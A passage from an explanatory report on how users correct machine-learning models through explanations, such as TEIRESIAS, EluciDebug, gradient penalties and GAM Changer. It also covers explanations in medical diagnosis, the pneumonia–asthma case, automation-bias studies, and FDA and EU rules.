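Finally, TEIRESIAS reruns the consultation with the saved answers, and the one new rule corrects all three errors. MYCIN now finds the category, so rule 184 no longer applies, and another rule that needed the category adds *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*.

The session shows how the method works, but it is weak evidence of how well experts could use it. Davis had created the fault by deleting a rule, so he knew that a single rule could repair it, and he had picked the rule that would demonstrate the most features. TEIRESIAS addresses the expert as "Dr. Davis", so the user was apparently the program's designer.

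The method also depends on MYCIN's interpreter working correctly. If an expert rejects a diagnosis but approves every rule and step, he can only report that he cannot find the error. Davis included this option as a last resort for faults in the code, which new rules would not fix. He also thought that adding one rule at a time suited a nearly finished knowledge base, not one still missing whole subjects.

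The final check covers only one patient. The clause about the gastrointestinal tract guaranteed that the rule would work in this case, but Davis acknowledged that the right condition might be broader. If so, MYCIN would still make the same mistake with a patient whose infection had entered by another route. Davis only briefly considered how a new rule would affect the rest of the knowledge base, and called it a difficult problem.

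TEIRESIAS also prompts the expert to explain why he added the rule, because old rules had sometimes baffled MYCIN's experts. He answers that the system had failed to conclude the category, which let Rule 184 reach a wrong identity. His answer describes the fault in the program but gives no medical justification for the rule.

### Explanations that users can edit

An email program that learns to sort messages uses numbers calculated from earlier messages, not written rules that a user could add to. Users usually correct it by moving a message to the right folder and hoping that the program changes the right numbers. If someone moves a message from Bob about hockey to the sports folder, the program may learn to put messages about hockey there, or it may learn to put messages from Bob there.

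Explanatory debugging is meant to remove this ambiguity. The system explains a prediction, the user corrects the reasons given, and the cycle repeats. *Explanatory Debugging* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2010) tested the idea with AutoCoder, a prototype that labelled passages of research transcripts with categories such as "Seeking Information". Users could delete the program's reasons or add new ones by highlighting words and punctuation.

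Seventy-four people each tried two of AutoCoder's four versions. The researchers tested whether participants' reasons helped by comparing a program that used both their labels and reasons with one that used the labels alone. The reasons improved accuracy significantly in only one version, by 18% on average, with individual results ranging from 33% worse to 204% better. This version added displays of the program's confidence in each prediction and of how often it predicted each category. In the other versions, many corrections did more harm than good. One of these had the same displays but also explained how the absence of a word affected a prediction, which many participants found confusing.

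The pie chart that showed the program's confidence also had a drawback. One participant said, "If I was undecided, the pie would help me decide." When that happened, the program's own guesses could end up in the labels meant to correct it.

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) then set out seven principles in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* and built a second prototype, EluciDebug, around them. EluciDebug looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders.

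| Principle | What it requires | How EluciDebug applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Be sound | The explanation does not make the model look simpler than it is | The size of each word on screen comes from the model's own probabilities |
| Be complete | The explanation leaves out nothing important | Users can see every word the model uses and the number of messages in each folder |
| Don't overwhelm | Users can take in the explanation | The model starts with only 10 words |
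| Be actionable | Users make corrections in the explanation itself | Users add words, remove them, or drag a bar to change their importance |
| Be reversible | Users can take back a harmful change | There is an undo button with no limit |
| Always honour feedback | Corrections change the model and keep their force | The position of a bar sets the word's weight |
| Show incremental changes | Users can see the effect of each action | Arrows mark changes in confidence, and a grey background marks messages with a new prediction |

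Soundness is close to what this report calls faithfulness. Completeness can overwhelm people, since a text classifier may use thousands of words. EluciDebug avoids this by using a model small enough to show in full. In the researchers' tests, using 50 words instead of 10 did not make the model more accurate.

### What happens when a user moves a bar

EluciDebug uses naive Bayes, a method that treats each word in a message as a separate piece of evidence. With two folders, hockey and baseball, the calculation comes down to a ratio:

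P(hockey | message) / P(baseball | message) = [P(hockey) / P(baseball)] × the product, over all the words in the message, of [P(word | hockey) / P(word | baseball)]

P(hockey) is the prior, the share of the training messages that are in the hockey folder. The program estimates the probability of a word in a folder as

P(word | folder) = (*p* + *F*) / (sum of *p* + sum of *F*)

where *F* is the number of times the word occurs in that folder's training messages and the sums run over all words. The number *p* is normally 1 and prevents a word that has never occurred in a folder from making the whole product zero. EluciDebug lets the user change *p*. Dragging a word's hockey bar upwards has the same effect as adding imaginary occurrences of the word to the hockey folder.

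Suppose the two folders are the same size, so the priors are equal. A message about hockey contains two words that the model uses. "Season" has a hockey-to-baseball ratio of 1:2, and "playoffs" has a ratio of 1.5:1. The product is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, so the probability of hockey is 0.75 / 1.75 = 0.43, and the message goes to the baseball folder. The user then drags the bar for "playoffs" until its ratio is 4:1. This raises the product to 2 and the probability of hockey to 0.67, so the message moves to the hockey folder.

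Another message, about baseball, contains "playoffs" and "stadium", which has a ratio of 1:3. Before the edit, its probability of hockey was 0.33, and the program sorted it correctly. With the new ratio for "playoffs", the product is 4 × 1/3 = 1.33 and the probability is 0.57, so the program wrongly puts the message in the hockey folder. The user could instead have changed the ratio for "season" to 1:1, which would have given the hockey message a probability of 0.60 without affecting the baseball message, though it would have affected any other message containing "season".

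An edit also affects words the user has not touched. Raising *p* for "playoffs" increases the total in the denominator, which makes every other word slightly less probable in the hockey folder. The example ignores this effect, which is small when the folder holds many words.

### The EluciDebug experiment

Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug with 77 people who had little or no programming experience. Forty used the full prototype, and the other 37 used a version without explanations that only let them assign messages to folders. Both groups started with five training messages in each folder and 1,185 unsorted ones, all from old internet discussion groups about hockey and baseball. They had 30 minutes to make the system's predictions as accurate as possible.

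The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines the share of a folder's messages that belong there with the share of all the messages that belong there that the program found.

| Average result | With explanations and edits | With labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Gain in F1 per action | 0.34% | 0.16% |
| Final F1 of the model that participants used | 0.85 | 0.77 |
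| Final F1 of a model using all words in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Score on a test of understanding, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

Each action by the first group, whether a label or an edit, improved the model about twice as much as a label from the second group. On average, people in the first group added 34.5 words to the model, adjusted words 18.3 times and removed 7.4 of its 10 starting words. They did not report a heavier workload.

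The first group's advantage in accuracy depended on the model being small. EluciDebug limited the second group's model to 10 words, which were chosen automatically. When the researchers later trained models on every word in the messages each group had labelled, the second group scored higher, with an F1 of 0.94 against 0.87. The first group's 0.87 ignored all their edits, yet it was slightly higher than the 0.85 they had reached with the edits and the small model. Editing explanations is therefore most useful when labelled examples are scarce, for instance when a user has just created a folder. Someone who can quickly label a couple of hundred messages may do better with plain labelling and a larger model.

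The first group also scored 52% higher on a test of understanding, in which people predicted how a program would sort 12 short messages about swimming and tennis, and said why. Most of the difference came from words with no obvious connection to either sport, on which the first group scored 6.8 out of 8 and the second 2.8. However, the researchers let the first group use a display of the program's important words during the test, so the score partly measures how well people could read that display. Few people in either group understood that the number of messages in a folder also affected the predictions. The first group averaged only 1.8 out of 8 here, even though the explanation had included it. People who understood the program better tended to end up with more accurate models, but the correlation was weak (0.28).

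### Correcting the reasons of a neural network

Bars work for naive Bayes because each one corresponds to a number in the formula. A neural network has far too many weights to display, and most of them mean nothing to a user. In *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni reviewed 15 studies in which people corrected language-processing models through explanations. Some systems changed the model's numbers directly, as EluciDebug does, while others changed the training data or the training process. They found no study that tested which approach suited which task or model.

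Changing the training data is the simplest way to correct a complex model, because it works with any model that can be retrained. In one test of LIME, crowdworkers saw its word scores for ten predictions and chose the words that should not have mattered. The researchers removed these words from the training data and retrained the model. After each of three rounds, the model performed better on new text.

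CAIPI, a method that Teso and Kersting published in 2019, adds examples instead of removing words. The program chooses an unlabelled example that is likely to be informative and shows the user its prediction and a LIME explanation. If the prediction is right but the reasons are wrong, the user can mark the words that should not count. The program then adds copies of the example to the training data, with those words changed and the label kept the same, so that the words become less useful for predicting the label. In the text experiment that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe, a simulated user treated a preselected 20% of the words as relevant, so the experiment could test the algorithm but not whether people would give such accurate feedback.

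Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, changed the training process. Training a network means adjusting its weights to reduce a number called the loss, which normally measures how wrong its answers are. Ross and colleagues added a penalty for wrong reasons. It uses input gradients, which measure how much the output would change if one input, such as a pixel, changed slightly. In simplified form, the new loss is

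loss = error in the answers + λ₁ × Σ (*A* × input gradient)² + λ₂ × Σ (weight)²

*A* is 1 for every input a person has marked as irrelevant and 0 for the rest, so the penalty applies only to the marked inputs. The number λ₁ sets how much reasons count compared with answers. The last term is a standard way to keep the weights small.

In one test, the network sorted tiny coloured images into two classes. It could get every answer right by checking either whether the four corners were the same colour or whether three pixels in the top row were all different colours. It always learned the corner rule. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, the network switched to the other rule. This took about 1,000 marked images, 5% of the data, or 50 if every batch of training images included marked ones.

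In another test, the researchers put a grey square in a corner of each image of a handwritten digit. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The network's accuracy was 99.6% in training and 55% in the test, compared with 96% in the test on ordinary digits. The explanations highlighted the square, and Ross and colleagues report that penalising the network for using it overcame the problem.

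These tests are good evidence that a person's stated reasons can change how a network works. In both tests, though, the researchers had designed the images and knew which pixels to mark. For users who do not know the right reasons, Ross and colleagues proposed training a series of networks, each penalised for relying on the inputs that mattered most to the earlier ones. An expert could then compare several accurate models and choose the one with the most sensible reasons. On the coloured images, the second network in the series found the rule about the top row without anyone marking pixels.

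### Correcting features, concepts and written reasons

Marking words or pixels one example at a time is slow. FIND, a tool from 2020, uses word clouds to show what individual parts of a trained network respond to. People pick out the learned features that are irrelevant to the task, and the tool disables those features and retrains the network using the rest. According to Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, it worked better on conspicuous faults, such as gender bias in detecting abusive language, than on subtler ones, such as a model trained on reviews of one type of product failing on reviews of another.

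The features a network learns by itself may not match anything people have a word for. In a concept bottleneck model, the developers instead choose and name the concepts in advance. One part of the network scores each concept, and a second part calculates the result from those scores alone. A junk-mail filter of this kind might use the concepts "known sender" and "asks for money". If it gave a school's letter a low score for "known sender", a parent could raise the score and the second part would recalculate the result.

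This corrects only one letter. The first part of the network will make the same mistake with the next one unless someone retrains it. The parent could instead change how much "known sender" counts in the second part, but that would affect all mail. Physicians can edit some clinical risk models in a similar way.

People can also correct a system in words, as they do with some robots. In a 2021 study by Yao and colleagues, people wrote how they would reason about cases a language model had got wrong. One person correcting a hate-speech detector wrote that if the word "dumb" came directly before a hateful word, both words and their combination should count for more. The system used such explanations to label more examples and to adjust the importance of the words during training. A separate bar for each word could not express this correction, since it depends on the order of the two words. The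 method took more effort than marking words, because people had to spell out a chain of reasoning in a form the system could apply.

### Choosing what to change

Users often don't know which edit to make, even when an explanation is clear and they can edit it. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2011) studied this in *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification*, with 22 students working in pairs on real emails from Enron, the US energy company. Each pair had 40 minutes to use a prototype with bars for about 6,000 different words. On average, a pair filed 16 messages and ran into 29 difficulties.

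Choosing a word or message to adjust accounted for 40% of the difficulties. The students rarely had trouble understanding the bars, but there were thousands of them. One pair considered "interview", "working", "scheduling" and "scientist" in turn, and found a reason to reject each. Of the students' requests for information, 42% were for concrete advice on which word to change, how much to change it, and what would happen if they did.

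EluciDebug's 10-word starting list was one remedy. A short list can leave out a rare word that would decide how a particular message is classified, so users also need to be able to add words, as EluciDebug allows. Kulesza and colleagues suggested another remedy, sensitivity analysis, which calculates how much a word's weight would have to change to alter a prediction. The program could then hide words that would make no difference. Users would see which edits could change the current message's classification, but not which would work best for future mail.

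### Repairs that cause new errors

The students' second most common difficulty, at 28%, was predicting how an edit would affect other messages, mainly because the program tended to put other messages in the largest folder. Students who concentrated on one folder at a time made it large, and a few more changes, even if correct in themselves, could then wrongly move dozens of messages into it.

Designers have tried to make these effects visible. AutoCoder showed how many passages each reason might affect, but many participants rated this count as unhelpful, and one said the number meant nothing to them. EluciDebug marked the messages whose predictions had changed, which gave users specific cases to check. ManiMatrix let users specify which kinds of errors mattered most to them, and then adjusted the model to reduce those errors.

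Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommend updating the overall results after every edit, because edits that improve single predictions can together make the model worse. But measuring overall accuracy requires messages whose correct folders are already known. This makes edits hardest to check for users with few labelled messages, who have the most to gain from editing explanations.

### Corrections based on a wrong explanation

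An unfaithful explanation can lead a careful user to make the wrong correction. Ross and colleagues produced an example by joining two unrelated datasets, so that each case combined four measurements of a flower with 30 measurements of a breast tumour. The network's accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when the researchers removed the flower measurements, so the network relied on them. But LIME identified only one measurement as important, and it came from the tumour. A user who trusted this explanation would have had no reason to mark the flower measurements as irrelevant.

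Input gradients did reveal the network's reliance on the flowers. Ross and colleagues suggest that LIME works best when it can hide meaningful pieces of the input, such as words, and may work poorly with continuous measurements. But gradients can mislead, because they measure only the effect of small changes around one case and may be close to zero when the network gives its answer a very high probability. A small gradient after a correction therefore does not prove that the network has stopped using an input. Removing or scrambling the input and seeing whether the predictions change is a more direct check, which the researchers used with the flower measurements and the grey squares.

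### Corrections that have no effect

A system can also accept a correction but change little in response. An earlier email prototype from the same research group as EluciDebug combined the weight a user gave a word with the weight the program had calculated. The result could be far from the user's value, and users were frustrated that the program seemed to "disobey" them. The 2011 prototype therefore set the weight close to the user's value.

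More training data can also dilute a correction. Suppose a word has occurred once in a folder and a user adds nine imaginary occurrences. Nine of the ten occurrences the program counts then come from the user's edit. If the user labels more messages and the real occurrences rise to 91, only nine out of 100 would come from the edit. EluciDebug prevents this by increasing the imaginary occurrences in proportion to the real ones, in this case to 819.

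Kulesza and colleagues argued for always honouring corrections, partly because a study of learning thermostats found that people stopped giving feedback when the device appeared to ignore it. But users make mistakes, as many did with AutoCoder, and a system that honours every correction will adopt those mistakes. EluciDebug applies users' corrections anyway and leaves them to notice and undo bad results. Ross and colleagues chose to penalise the use of marked inputs rather than ban it, because the person marking them may be wrong. Their network can still use a marked input if the gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty, so a user who had marked it correctly would need a way to find out that the network still relied on it.

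## How are explanations used in medical diagnosis now?

Physicians today can usually accept or reject a diagnostic program's advice but, unlike EluciDebug's users, can seldom edit the reasons behind it. Large language models, such as the GPT-4 model behind ChatGPT, can now write a fluent paragraph supporting any diagnosis they propose, and many recent trials test the effects of physicians using them.

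### Written rationales from language models

Trials of AI assistance for physicians have had mixed results so far. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials. In the first, by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well alone. In the second, on decisions about patient care, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. In the third, by Everett and colleagues (2026), the AI gave either the first opinion or the second. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but the trial did not show that physicians working with the AI did better than the AI alone.

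These assistants give answers and reasons together, so the trials do not show how much the reasons contribute. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* examines this question with radiologists. In an earlier version of the study, released in 2025, radiologists made 2,020 assessments of cases with images. Some had no help, while others saw a diagnosis alone, a comparison of several possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw the reasoning were 12.2% more accurate than those without help and 7.2% more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis alone. Those who saw the comparison were slightly less accurate than those who saw a diagnosis alone, so adding text was not enough by itself to improve accuracy.

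Wrong advice is the main danger. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model-Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among Physicians Trained in AI Literacy*, gave 44 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of the physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Their diagnostic accuracy averaged 73%, against 85% for those who received error-free advice, even though all of the physicians had taken a course on using AI. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a web-based study of physicians, reports both improved accuracy and over-reliance.

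A written rationale gives limited protection because of how the model produces it. A language model generates text one word or part of a word at a time, basing each choice on the text so far. If the diagnosis comes first, the model then generates reasons that fit it. If the reasoning comes first, it can influence the diagnosis, but it may still leave out something that influenced the diagnosis more. A physician can check whether the argument is sound by comparing it with the patient's chart and the medical literature, but this doesn't show whether the rationale reflects how the model reached the diagnosis.

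Physicians notice when a model's argument is weak. According to *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), their scepticism often came from not seeing how the model had gathered its evidence, and the models frequently gave an inadequate rationale even for a correct diagnosis. In one case, a model suggested a large infusion of fluid for a patient whose kidneys had failed after heart failure. Extra fluid can be dangerous for such a patient, and a physician would recognise this without knowing how the model works.

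### Findings for and against a disease

DXplain, which Massachusetts General Hospital introduced in the 1980s, presents its reasons more systematically. The physician enters the patient's symptoms, signs and test results, and the program returns a ranked list of diseases. For any disease on the list, the physician can ask which findings support it, which findings the disease would not explain, and which further findings would make it more likely. Hospitals and medical schools came to use DXplain regularly, both for teaching and for difficult cases.

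People wrote the knowledge behind the list, as they did with MYCIN's rules. DXplain's editors score each pair of a disease and a finding on how often the finding occurs in the disease and how strongly it suggests the disease. Fever, for example, is common in pneumonia but suggests it only weakly, because many other diseases cause fever. The editors also score how important it is for a diagnosis to account for each finding.

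The display can report these scores accurately, so a physician who disagrees with the ranking can see that a finding counted heavily. It cannot justify the scores, because it does not show which patients or studies led the editors to choose them. A disease missing from the knowledge base will not appear in the list, however well it fits the findings.

### Factors beside a risk score

Hospitals also use programs that monitor every patient's record and raise alerts. Epic, a US maker of hospital record software, supplies one for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It calculates a score and lists the items in the record that contributed to it, such as a fast heart rate. The original version used a form of logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so the program could use each weighted input as a measure of that item's contribution.

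Such a list does not show how good the score is. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) checked Epic's model against the records of a Michigan hospital. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Even if every factor on the display had been correct and medically sensible, clinicians would not have known from it that the model missed most cases. Epic later revised the model.

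More complex models have no simple sum to read. Lundberg and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Machine-Learning Predictions for the Prevention of Hypoxaemia During Surgery*, built a prototype that estimates the risk that a patient's blood oxygen will fall too low in the next five minutes. They trained it on records of more than 50,000 operations. To explain each estimate, it uses Shapley values, which come from game theory:

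score of a factor = the average, over every order in which the factors could become known, of the change in the estimate when this factor becomes known

Suppose the average risk is 10%. Knowing only that the patient is taking shallow breaths would raise the estimate to 16%, knowing only that the patient's weight is high would raise it to 14%, and knowing both would raise it to 30%. If breathing is considered first, it adds 6 points and weight adds 14. If weight is considered first, it adds 4 and breathing adds 16. The averages are 11 for breathing and 9 for weight, which add up to the full 20-point rise. But the anaesthesiologist sees only the 11 and the 9, and cannot tell that half of the rise comes from the combination of the two factors. These scores also don't show that changing a factor would lower the risk, because the model learned which factors accompany low oxygen, not which ones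 cause it.

Five anaesthesiologists tested the prototype on recorded operations, and their predictions improved. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that anaesthesiologists who now anticipate 15% of these events could anticipate 30% with its help. The prototype showed both the risk estimate and the factors, so we can't tell from this test how much the factors added.

### Heat maps and similar cases

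The usual explanation for a scan is a heat map laid over the image. One method, SmoothGrad, uses the same input gradients that Ross and colleagues used to correct their networks. The gradients for a single image are often speckled, so SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image, calculates the gradients for each copy and averages them. Another popular method, Grad-CAM, uses larger patterns inside the network and produces a smoother but coarser map.

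A heat map shows which parts of an image the network was sensitive to, but not what it detected there. A bright patch on a lung could mean the network responded to fluid, the edge of a rib, or a tube inserted because the patient was already ill.

The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first without AI, then with the AI's prediction, and finally with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% when the map was added, but the second increase was not statistically significant. In another of the eight studies, 97 clinicians were surveyed and gave Grad-CAM high ratings for understandability and trust. Clinicians may therefore rate a display highly even if it does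 little to improve their accuracy.

A pathologist may learn more from a similar case in another patient than from a coloured patch on an image. In *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, Cai and colleagues (2019) worked with SMILY, a Google prototype that finds similar images of tissue. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the program retrieves the stored images whose numbers are closest to those of the new image. The pathologist can then compare the new tissue with cases already diagnosed.

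Two images may have similar numbers because they share something irrelevant, such as the colour of the stain. The researchers therefore let users mark the region that mattered, choose good examples from the results, or ask for more or less of a named feature. Twelve pathologists who tried these tools found the results more useful. Their corrections changed the search but not the network. The retrieved cases also would not explain why another program had classified the tissue as cancer.

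### The pneumonia model and asthma

These displays each explain one patient's result, but a display of a whole model led researchers to a more dangerous kind of fault. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, traces the case to a US project in the mid-1990s that compared methods for predicting which patients would die of pneumonia. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients.

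The project measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Random guessing scores 0.5. On one dataset, neural networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. A less accurate method that produced readable rules had learned the rule that a history of asthma lowered the risk of death.

The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without it, their risk would have been much higher. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit might have sent home the patients who most needed to stay.

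The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowered risk. They could have corrected this, for example by retraining the networks without the asthma input, but they did not know what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women had also received more aggressive treatment, a network could have recommended sending them home too. The project chose logistic regression for use with patients. That model had learned the same pattern about asthma, but the researchers could see the weight and change it.

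Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each, and trained a model that was both accurate and readable. Its formula is

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

E[y] is the probability of death, and *g* converts it to log odds, the logarithm of the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. β₀ is the baseline. Each fⱼ scores one fact, such as age, with a curve that can take any shape, whereas logistic regression allows only a straight line. Each fᵢⱼ scores a pair of facts, such as age and cancer, and the model used 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees and is much harder to read.

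The model adds the scores together, so a person can inspect each graph separately. The average score on every graph is zero, so a score below zero lowers the predicted risk. Patients with asthma scored below zero on the asthma graph. This graph appeared with the others, so people could see the fault without first suspecting it and asking about it.

Suppose a patient's other scores and the baseline add up to −1.0, which corresponds to a 27% risk of death. If asthma contributes −0.3, the total falls to −1.3 and the risk to 21%. A hospital that admitted patients with a risk above 25% would send this patient home because of the asthma.

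Caruana and colleagues could repair the model by setting the asthma scores to zero or by redrawing the graph so that asthma raised the risk. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, and they suspected the same cause. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, explains that the 1990s project missed the problem with chest pain because the rule-based system had produced no rule about it. The researchers believe that the old neural network had also learned this pattern.

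The graphs show what the model has learned, but they do not identify causes. People who knew about asthma had to recognise that the learned pattern was dangerous, and they could easily have missed a false pattern that agreed with medical expectations. The model also divides effects among related facts, so the graphs change if someone removes a fact and retrains the model. For the same reason, setting the asthma score to zero may leave some of the effect of intensive care in the scores for wheezing or lung disease.

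Whether the asthma graph shows a fault depends on what the model is used for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the unedited model suits a health insurer, which wants to predict what will happen to patients under normal care. The model needs repair before a hospital uses it to decide what care patients get.

### Editing the graphs

Repairing such a model used to require programming. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool that lets a physician select part of a graph and drag, flatten or smooth it, or make it rise steadily. Two physicians on the research team tried it on models for pneumonia and sepsis.

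The sepsis model was built from the records of 26,564 children and predicted which of them should receive treatment. Its risk score dipped for temperatures between 103 and 104°F, which made no medical sense. The team suspected that physicians had waited to see whether medicine would lower the fever, so sepsis treatment came too late to be counted in the data. They flattened the dip because it could make a sick child look healthier. The physician considered a model "deeply safer" with its unpredictable behaviors removed.

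In the pneumonia model, the team set the asthma scores to zero, which gave asthmatic patients an average risk. They called this edit conservative because the true risk might be higher. They also found that predicted risk fell after age 100 to about that of someone 30 years younger, so they raised it to match slightly younger patients. The edit affected 28 patients in the sample, produced two new false alarms and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.0004. The tool also displayed the affected patients' other characteristics; they were disproportionately women.

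Harmful edits are hard to notice when overall accuracy changes so little, so GAM Changer can also measure accuracy within the edited range or within a group such as women. These figures can also be misleading. The asthmatic patients in the test data had received intensive care too, so an edit that is right for deciding whom to admit could make the model look less accurate.

Edits also reflect values. The physician preferred false alarms to missed cases of sepsis and edited the model accordingly. Wang and colleagues note that false alarms do more harm in prostate cancer screening, where they would make different choices. One of seven data scientists who tested GAM Changer worried about irresponsible edits: "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want." The tool records every edit, lets users undo it and makes them confirm all changes before saving. Wang and colleagues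 acknowledge that these measures cannot rule out bias or deliberate manipulation.

The team planned to adapt the edited sepsis model for a large hospital and track its performance there. The 2022 results therefore show that physicians can make such edits, but not whether the edits improved care.

### When the model is biased

Judging a model is harder for a clinician with a patient waiting than it was for Caruana's team, who had time to study theirs before anyone used it. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether heat maps would help clinicians notice that a model was wrong.

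The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Each participant first assessed two patients without AI, then six more with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

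| What clinicians saw | Change from baseline, in percentage points | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (baseline) | | 73.0% |
| Standard model | +2.9 | 75.9% |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 | 77.4% |
| Biased model | −11.3 | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 | 63.9% |

The harm from the biased predictions was much larger than the benefit from the standard ones. Heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the loss, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the experiment does not rule out a moderate benefit or a small harm from them. It also used written cases, in which clinicians could not examine the patient or order another test.

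Some of the heat maps revealed the model's bias to people who could interpret them. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a map that highlighted low bone density in patients over 80, which was irrelevant to the diagnosis. To benefit from this map, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, infer that the model was responding to age, and discard a prediction that might have looked reasonable.

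### Explanations or validated performance?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021) that current explanation methods cannot reassure a clinician about a single decision. They recommended thorough validation instead, including tests on patients from other hospitals. Physicians prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, which gives this view some precedent. Interviews with clinicians about a sepsis alert in hospital use also give it some support. Henry and colleagues (2022) found that clinicians could come to trust the alert through experience, validation and expert endorsement, without a deep understanding of machine learning.

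Alam and Mueller (2021), in *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, argue that physicians and patients may ignore a correct diagnosis if it comes without reasons. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explanations made good advice more effective, but the researchers included only cases in which the advice was correct. Anything that made clinicians agree more often would therefore have improved accuracy, including a persuasive explanation with no useful content. A study of insulin dosing, *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, checked for this by shuffling the contributions of the factors in 10 cases without telling the clinicians that the explanations were faulty.

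Validation can also miss harmful errors, as the asthma case shows. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would have confirmed that asthmatic patients rarely died, because those patients would also have gone to intensive care. Only a trial in which the model influenced admissions could have revealed the harm directly, and that trial would have put patients at risk.

The evidence is therefore stronger for using explanations to inspect a model before it is used than for using them to protect clinicians from its errors during diagnosis. Experts who had time to study the pneumonia model found several dangerous patterns, whereas heat maps did not reliably protect clinicians from a biased model. Explanations during diagnosis may still help, since step-by-step reasoning did improve on a diagnosis alone in the radiology experiment with language models.

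### What US and EU rules require

US law gives developers a reason to provide explanations: software that meets four conditions does not count as a medical device and avoids the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) requirements for devices. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, sets out the agency's interpretation. To qualify, the software must

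- not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace;
- work with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines;
- support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement;
- enable the professional to "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

For the last condition, the FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the information it needs. They should also describe in plain language how the method works, what data it was developed from and how it performed in clinical studies. The output should include relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected data.

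One of the FDA's examples is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases and published summary results. It still doesn't meet the FDA's criteria, because it doesn't adequately disclose which information it uses from the patient's record, give enough detail about the data behind it, or identify the variables that most influenced the recommendation.

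Many of the systems described above count as devices however well they explain their output. A program that adds a heat map to a scan is a device because it analyses an image. A sepsis alarm is also a device, partly because the FDA thinks that professionals are unlikely to have time to review the basis of an urgent recommendation. The agency cites automation bias, its term for over-reliance, which grows under time pressure. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA has not defined when a decision is "time critical".

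Software that lists possible diagnoses based on symptoms and laboratory values, as DXplain does, has a better chance of avoiding the device requirements. The 2026 guidance also relaxes the rules for software that offers only one recommendation. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements for such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other conditions.

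The European Union's AI Act instead places duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that an outside body must assess. Developers must make such a system transparent enough for a hospital to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, include information that helps explain its output. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and override its results. The Act does not prescribe a form of explanation, such as a heat map or a list of factors.

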